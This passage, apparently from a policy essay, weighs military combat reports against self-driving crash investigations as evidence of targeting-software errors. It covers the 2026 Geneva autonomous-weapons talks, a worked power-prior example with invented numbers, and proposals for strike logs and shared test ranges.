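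The Tempe and San Francisco crashes are the only cases in which investigators used logs to identify a software error that helped cause a death or serious injury. Even these were only partly failures of learned models, because Uber's engineers wrote the code that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, and Cruise's software was following a programmed instruction when it pulled over.

The military reports are good evidence that armies use learned models and that those models make mistakes. They are much weaker evidence of harm, and no row has an error rate that anyone could apply to a different system.

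### What people cited in Geneva

In November 2026 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to review it. Campaigners who wanted new rules on autonomous weapons pointed to current wars. The International Committee of the Red Cross wrote in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), prepared for the conference, that such weapons are "already a reality". In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International called them "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and cited growing reports that armies were testing and deploying them.

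Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) gives examples from four wars. Drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. In Ukraine, software takes control of many drones for the last 500 metres. The Pentagon is using tools such as Claude against Iran.

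At most, these examples show that machine-learning targeting has been used in combat. The Sudanese figure covers drone strikes in general, and a drone can be "semi-autonomous" without any machine learning. The Israeli figure is the number of detections, with no indication of how many were wrong. None of the four examples includes a mistake by a model.

The Red Cross could be right that autonomous weapons exist even if no learned model had ever chosen a target, because rule-based software can also select and attack targets. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a report from the same month by the US broadcaster NPR, states that people still control the weapons in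 Ukraine and Gaza remotely, which is hard to reconcile with drones that fly the last 500 metres themselves. Both descriptions are partly right, since a person usually picks the target and the software steers.

The Red Cross's legal adviser Georgia Haines told NPR that autonomous weapons might not be able to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender, and that the risk of misidentification was therefore "incredibly high". She was reasoning from what the technology can do, not from a count of mistakes. Neither the self-driving nor the military evidence could supply that count, because cars never have to recognise a surrender and the reports on Maven, Lavender and Ukrainian drones don't include a test of it.

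The quality of the evidence probably had little effect on the outcome. The convention works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and Israel could block a binding mandate without disputing any of these examples. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

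### Which record should lead?

The argument for relying on combat evidence is that it bears directly on weapons, whereas a crash report, even if true, must also be shown to be relevant to them. Shabibi writes that "some analysis is possible" despite the secrecy, and offers his comparison of deaths in Somalia.

His comparison is direct evidence about a war but only indirect evidence about software, because he couldn't know which strikes began with a detection. A crash log, such as the one from Tempe, is direct evidence about what the software did, moment by moment, but predicting a drone's behaviour from it takes an inference. So directness can't settle which record should count for more until we ask what each one is direct evidence about.

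Combat reports also influence people more than their quality justifies. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako writes that even disputed or misunderstood claims can shape military doctrine, purchases and diplomacy before anyone has settled the facts. He sees this as a reason to take the "Terminator mode" story seriously, but it is an equally good reason for caution, because the story depends on one manufacturer.

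Cummings is the clearest advocate of relying on the driving record. Her premise that militaries do not share their performance problems is still mostly true, but it supports her conclusion less well because outsiders can learn about those problems anyway. Militaries released very little of what the public knows about Maven's and Lavender's mistakes. The rest came from insiders, whose accounts Manson and Abraham published. But insiders rarely bring logs, so her argument still holds for any question that needs them.

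She also compares systems on a chart with two axes, how much harm a failure could do and how unpredictable the software is. She places generative AI in weapons at the highest risk, with self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft just below it. The chart explains why she considers cars closely related to weapons, but it reflects her own judgement and doesn't measure how similar their errors are.

Others doubt that the combat evidence is good enough. The analyst Noah Sylvia, who wrote RUSI's article on Gaza, thinks outsiders cannot fully judge the evidence without access to the Israeli army's systems. Mako expects drones without a data link to leave even less to examine.

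Neither of them discusses cars, but Cummings gives a reason to doubt the driving record too. Although investigators can explain much of what happened in two crashes, she writes that nobody knows what causes the possible false detections that make up her largest group of crashes. There is some evidence that shadows cause them, and she suggests that a low sun could also be a factor.

So neither record seems good enough to predict how often a given weapon will make mistakes. For narrower questions, which record is better evidence depends on the kind of software the weapon uses.

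### Matching the comparison to the system

Self-driving cars most closely resemble Project Maven's detectors and drone guidance, because all of them have to find objects in images and follow them from frame to frame. The flickering boxes in Maven's early software were also much like the changing labels in the Tempe crash. The Tempe log shows that those changes spoiled the car's prediction of where the woman was going, but no published account explains whether Maven's flicker affected what the software did next.

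A drone developer could learn from that even though the accident happened on a road. Lessons from other driving failures transfer badly, even to image recognition. Cummings mentions Waymo cars that drove into flooded roads, and explains that laser range-finders cannot sense water depth and have blind spots for long, thin objects. A cheap attack drone with only a camera has no laser and does not need to measure water depth. A car that relied only on cameras would be a better comparison.

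The consequences of a false detection differ too. A pilot-controlled drone might only show an empty box on the screen, but one that chose its own targets might dive into a bush and destroy itself.

Lavender scores people from their phone records, so it has little in common with a self-driving car. A better civilian comparison is the hospital model that underrated the risk to pneumonia patients with asthma. The hospital's own treatment of such patients had shaped the model's training records. According to one of Abraham's sources, a loose idea of who was a Hamas operative shaped Lavender's in a similar way. Neither system could detect that its training examples were misleading.

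The Minab strike is different again, because the known mistake was a database entry that nobody had corrected. The San Francisco crash involved a similar mistake, since the car rejected a safe place to stay partly because someone had mislabelled a lane edge on its digital map. That might be useful to someone who designs checks on stored data, but it wasn't a mistake in the car's perception, so it doesn't show whether a detector would have recognised the school.

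The driving record is also a poor guide to language models that rank targets. Cummings's evidence against using these models in weapons comes mostly from tests of the models themselves, such as those showing failures at spatial reasoning, so her argument about them depends little on self-driving evidence.

### What each record can show

The military evidence is now enough to show that learned models make mistakes in real use. Insiders have described such mistakes in both Maven and Lavender. Someone trying to persuade a parliament that targeting software makes mistakes no longer needs evidence from self-driving cars.

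The two records explain different parts of a failure. The best military evidence, the recovery of Maven's scores in Ukraine after retraining, bears on why the labels were wrong, but nobody has published what happened to a wrong label after it appeared on an American officer's screen. In the Tempe self-driving crash, the NTSB could not explain why the software took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, but it could trace the wrong label through the prediction and the braking to the impact. Together, the two records explain a failure more completely than either does alone, though no investigator has traced both parts in a single system.

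Neither record provides a good estimate of how often the software makes recognition errors. The driving data have a denominator because companies count their miles, and Waymo's comparisons cover more than 50 million of them. But a mile of road may contain no pedestrians or a hundred, so miles are a poor substitute for the number of objects the software had to recognise. Most military systems have no public denominator. Lavender's 10 per cent error rate comes from a sample of several hundred people, which is more than Maven's critics or defenders have published.

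Pedestrians don't disguise themselves, so the self-driving evidence doesn't cover deliberate deception. The military evidence includes cases of Russian crews painting stripes on their vehicles to fool drones, but no count of how many drones were fooled.

The evidence on human reviewers is mixed. Camera and phone records in Tempe show exactly how long the safety driver looked away. No comparable records exist for officers who approve strikes, but the military testimony is better evidence of what they thought their job was. B. thought it was enough to check that the marked person was a man. The driving record could not have revealed this practice, because a safety driver's job is to stop the car from hitting things, not to confirm one fact about each of them.

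Neither record shows what share of the software's mistakes reviewers catch. Calculating that share requires counting both the errors people corrected and the errors they missed. Remote operators at self-driving companies could supply the first count, as could military analysts who reject boxes on a screen. Cummings doubts that people can catch weapons' errors one by one, because weapons move too fast for people to oversee. She wants the software certified before it is used, so she puts more weight on testing than on review.

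### Borrowing driving data at a discount

If driving data are relevant to weapons but less so than military data, it seems sensible to give them less weight. Statisticians have a method for this called the power prior, which medical researchers use to include patient data from an earlier trial run under slightly different conditions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector made 40 errors in 100 military tests, while similar software made 100 errors in 10,000 encounters on the road. Call the detector's true error rate in military use *p*. Before seeing any data, one could treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The data then make some values more plausible than others. How well a particular value of *p* explains 40 errors and 60 correct answers is proportional to

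p⁴⁰ × (1 − p)⁶⁰

The data are most probable when *p* is 0.4. With a uniform prior, the average of all values of *p*, weighted by how well each fits the data, is (40 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 40.2 per cent. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one error and one correct answer to the tests.

If the road were exactly like the battlefield, one could multiply by the matching expression for the driving data, p¹⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁹⁹⁰⁰. The power prior first raises that expression to a power *w*, somewhere between 0 and 1. This multiplies both exponents by *w*, so a weight of 0.01 turns 100 errors in 10,000 encounters into one error in 100. The estimate becomes

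estimate = (41 + 100w) / (102 + 10,000w)

| Weight on driving data | Driving data count as | Estimated military error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 40.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 errors in 10 | 36.7% |
| 1% | 1 error in 100 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 10 errors in 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 100% | 100 errors in 10,000 | 1.4% |

Even a 1 per cent weight on the driving data cuts the estimate almost in half. The driving record is so much larger that one-hundredth of it counts as much as all the military tests, which puts the estimate about halfway between 40 per cent and 1 per cent. At a weight of 10 per cent, the driving data dominate the estimate.

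The estimate also looks more certain as it becomes less accurate. Without borrowing, there is a 95 per cent chance that the error rate is between about 31 and 50 per cent. When the borrowed data get a weight of 10 per cent, that range shrinks to roughly 3 to 6 per cent. A detector that was wrong 4.6 per cent of the time would almost never make 40 errors in 100 tests, so the narrower range is nearly incompatible with the only military data available.

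Some methods set the weight according to how well the two data sets agree. Here they disagree so badly that such a method would give the driving data almost no weight, and the estimate would stay near 40 per cent. The driving data would get more weight if the detector had made only one error in its 100 tests. But one error in 100 is compatible with any true error rate from almost zero to more than 5 per cent, so the apparent agreement would be weak evidence that roads and battlefields are alike.

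Nobody can currently measure the right weight, because that would take published error rates for several weapons and several cars, counted in the same way, to see how closely one set predicts the other. Armies haven't published such rates, and if they did, the obvious choice would be to use them directly. The 10,000 encounters are also imaginary, because the public driving record counts crashes and miles but not the times the software identified something correctly.

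So driving data can't supply an error rate for weapons, even with a reduced weight. They can still show how a model fails, and that use doesn't require a weight. After reading about the Tempe crash, an engineer who works on drone guidance could make the software's label switch between "truck" and "car" in a recorded video, and check whether the software discards the vehicle's past positions. If it does, the engineer has found a serious fault. The test takes an afternoon, and it is worth running whether the drone loses its target once in ten flights or once in a thousand.

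### Logs, tests and shared ranges

Most of the gaps in the military rows of the table come from missing records. CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved at al-Qaim. A log for each strike could fix that if it included:

- the name and version of any software that flagged, ranked or tracked the target, and whether it was a learned model
- the image or record that the software processed, with its output and confidence score
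- the times at which the output appeared and an officer approved the strike, and what else the officer had looked at
- what anybody later found out about the target

These entries would supply evidence for the first four parts of the five-part test. Calculating the rate would also require a count of all outputs, including those that officers rejected.

The software version matters because an update can change what a drone can do. Mako points out that armies built their rules around hardware, which they test, buy and then maintain, whereas a drone may get such an update within a week. An error found in March may be impossible to reproduce in April unless somebody has kept the old model.

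Logs of strikes that led to complaints would still be an unrepresentative sample. Investigating strikes picked at random, whether or not anyone has complained, would give a better estimate of the error rate. If about 5 per cent had hit a misidentified target, investigating some 460 strikes would usually estimate that share to within two percentage points. Sylvia argues that Israel was well placed to do something like this, because it could compare local journalists' reports and health ministry records with its own constant surveillance. He saw no sign that Israel was learning from its strikes, and Abraham's sources said that the army had stopped assessing the damage after attacks on junior militants.

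Without such feedback, Sylvia adds, a model repeats its errors and may get worse as conditions move away from its training data. He also writes that any failures of accuracy must be "blamed solely on human choices". That is a defensible view of responsibility, since people decide to deploy the software and how closely to check it, but it would be a bad rule for an investigation. An inquiry into the Tempe crash that looked only at the driver's phone use would never have found the erased positions.

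Publishing test results would take less work than investigating strikes. An army could release the number of images, how many contained targets, and the detector's precision and recall in clear weather and in snow, without releasing the images. Ukraine's Avengers team already has test images that developers haven't trained on, so it would mostly need permission to publish the results. The Ukrainian government may be more willing than most. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a news report on the Geneva conference, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a binding protocol. But the government could still keep its test results secret while it is at war.

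Cummings proposes that the UN, NATO and interested countries jointly build physical test ranges, with specific protocols instead of general principles. Partnerships with companies could help cover the cost. She wants the ranges partly because the US government has cut its own staff for testing AI. Testers there could properly count software errors, such as mislabeled trucks. But the data would not automatically become public, since Cummings describes them as a benefit for participating countries. The tests also would not show how often tired officers approve the software's errors.

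### The objection from secrecy

Armies have a good reason not to publish everything. If an enemy learned that a detector finds only a third of tanks in snow, it would move its tanks when it snowed. Precise details about which patterns cause the detector to make errors would help the enemy even more.

This argument justifies less secrecy than armies usually claim. It applies to current weaknesses, so an army could publish results for a model it has replaced, although some weaknesses may survive retraining. It doesn't justify hiding whether AI was used in a strike two years ago, which was the question at al-Qaim. An independent body could also read the full logs in private and publish only the totals. The Pentagon could have told the public how many of its February 2024 strikes began with a computer-vision detection without revealing anything about how to avoid detection.

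Enemies also find weaknesses on their own. Russian crews started painting stripes without a Ukrainian test report. Secrecy about old failures often does the most to keep information from people on the army's own side, such as legislators and allied forces, who can't run experiments on the battlefield.

Some obstacles are technical. Attack drones usually destroy their own records, so the weapons with the least human control would have the least complete logs, though a unit could still log the software version, search area and launch time. A rule could require autonomous weapons to keep or transmit their final images, but armies would object to the cost and to radio transmissions that an enemy might detect.

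An army might also resist logs because they might prove it broke the law. Mako notes that violations are easier to deny when weapons leave little evidence. An army that expects to be accused has little incentive to record more, and voluntary standards would do little to change that. He nevertheless recommends that the United States push for international standards on testing, evaluation and accountability, because he thinks adversaries might ignore or evade a binding ban. According to WGCU, the United States proposed non-binding guidelines over five years in Geneva, so voluntary standards are probably the most it would accept.

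The experts who now have two years to write an instrument could include a duty to keep logs, but it would not apply to Maven or Lavender unless they also widened the definition under discussion. Those two systems have the most testimony about errors, and their logs would be the easiest to keep because the systems run on servers rather than on drones that explode.
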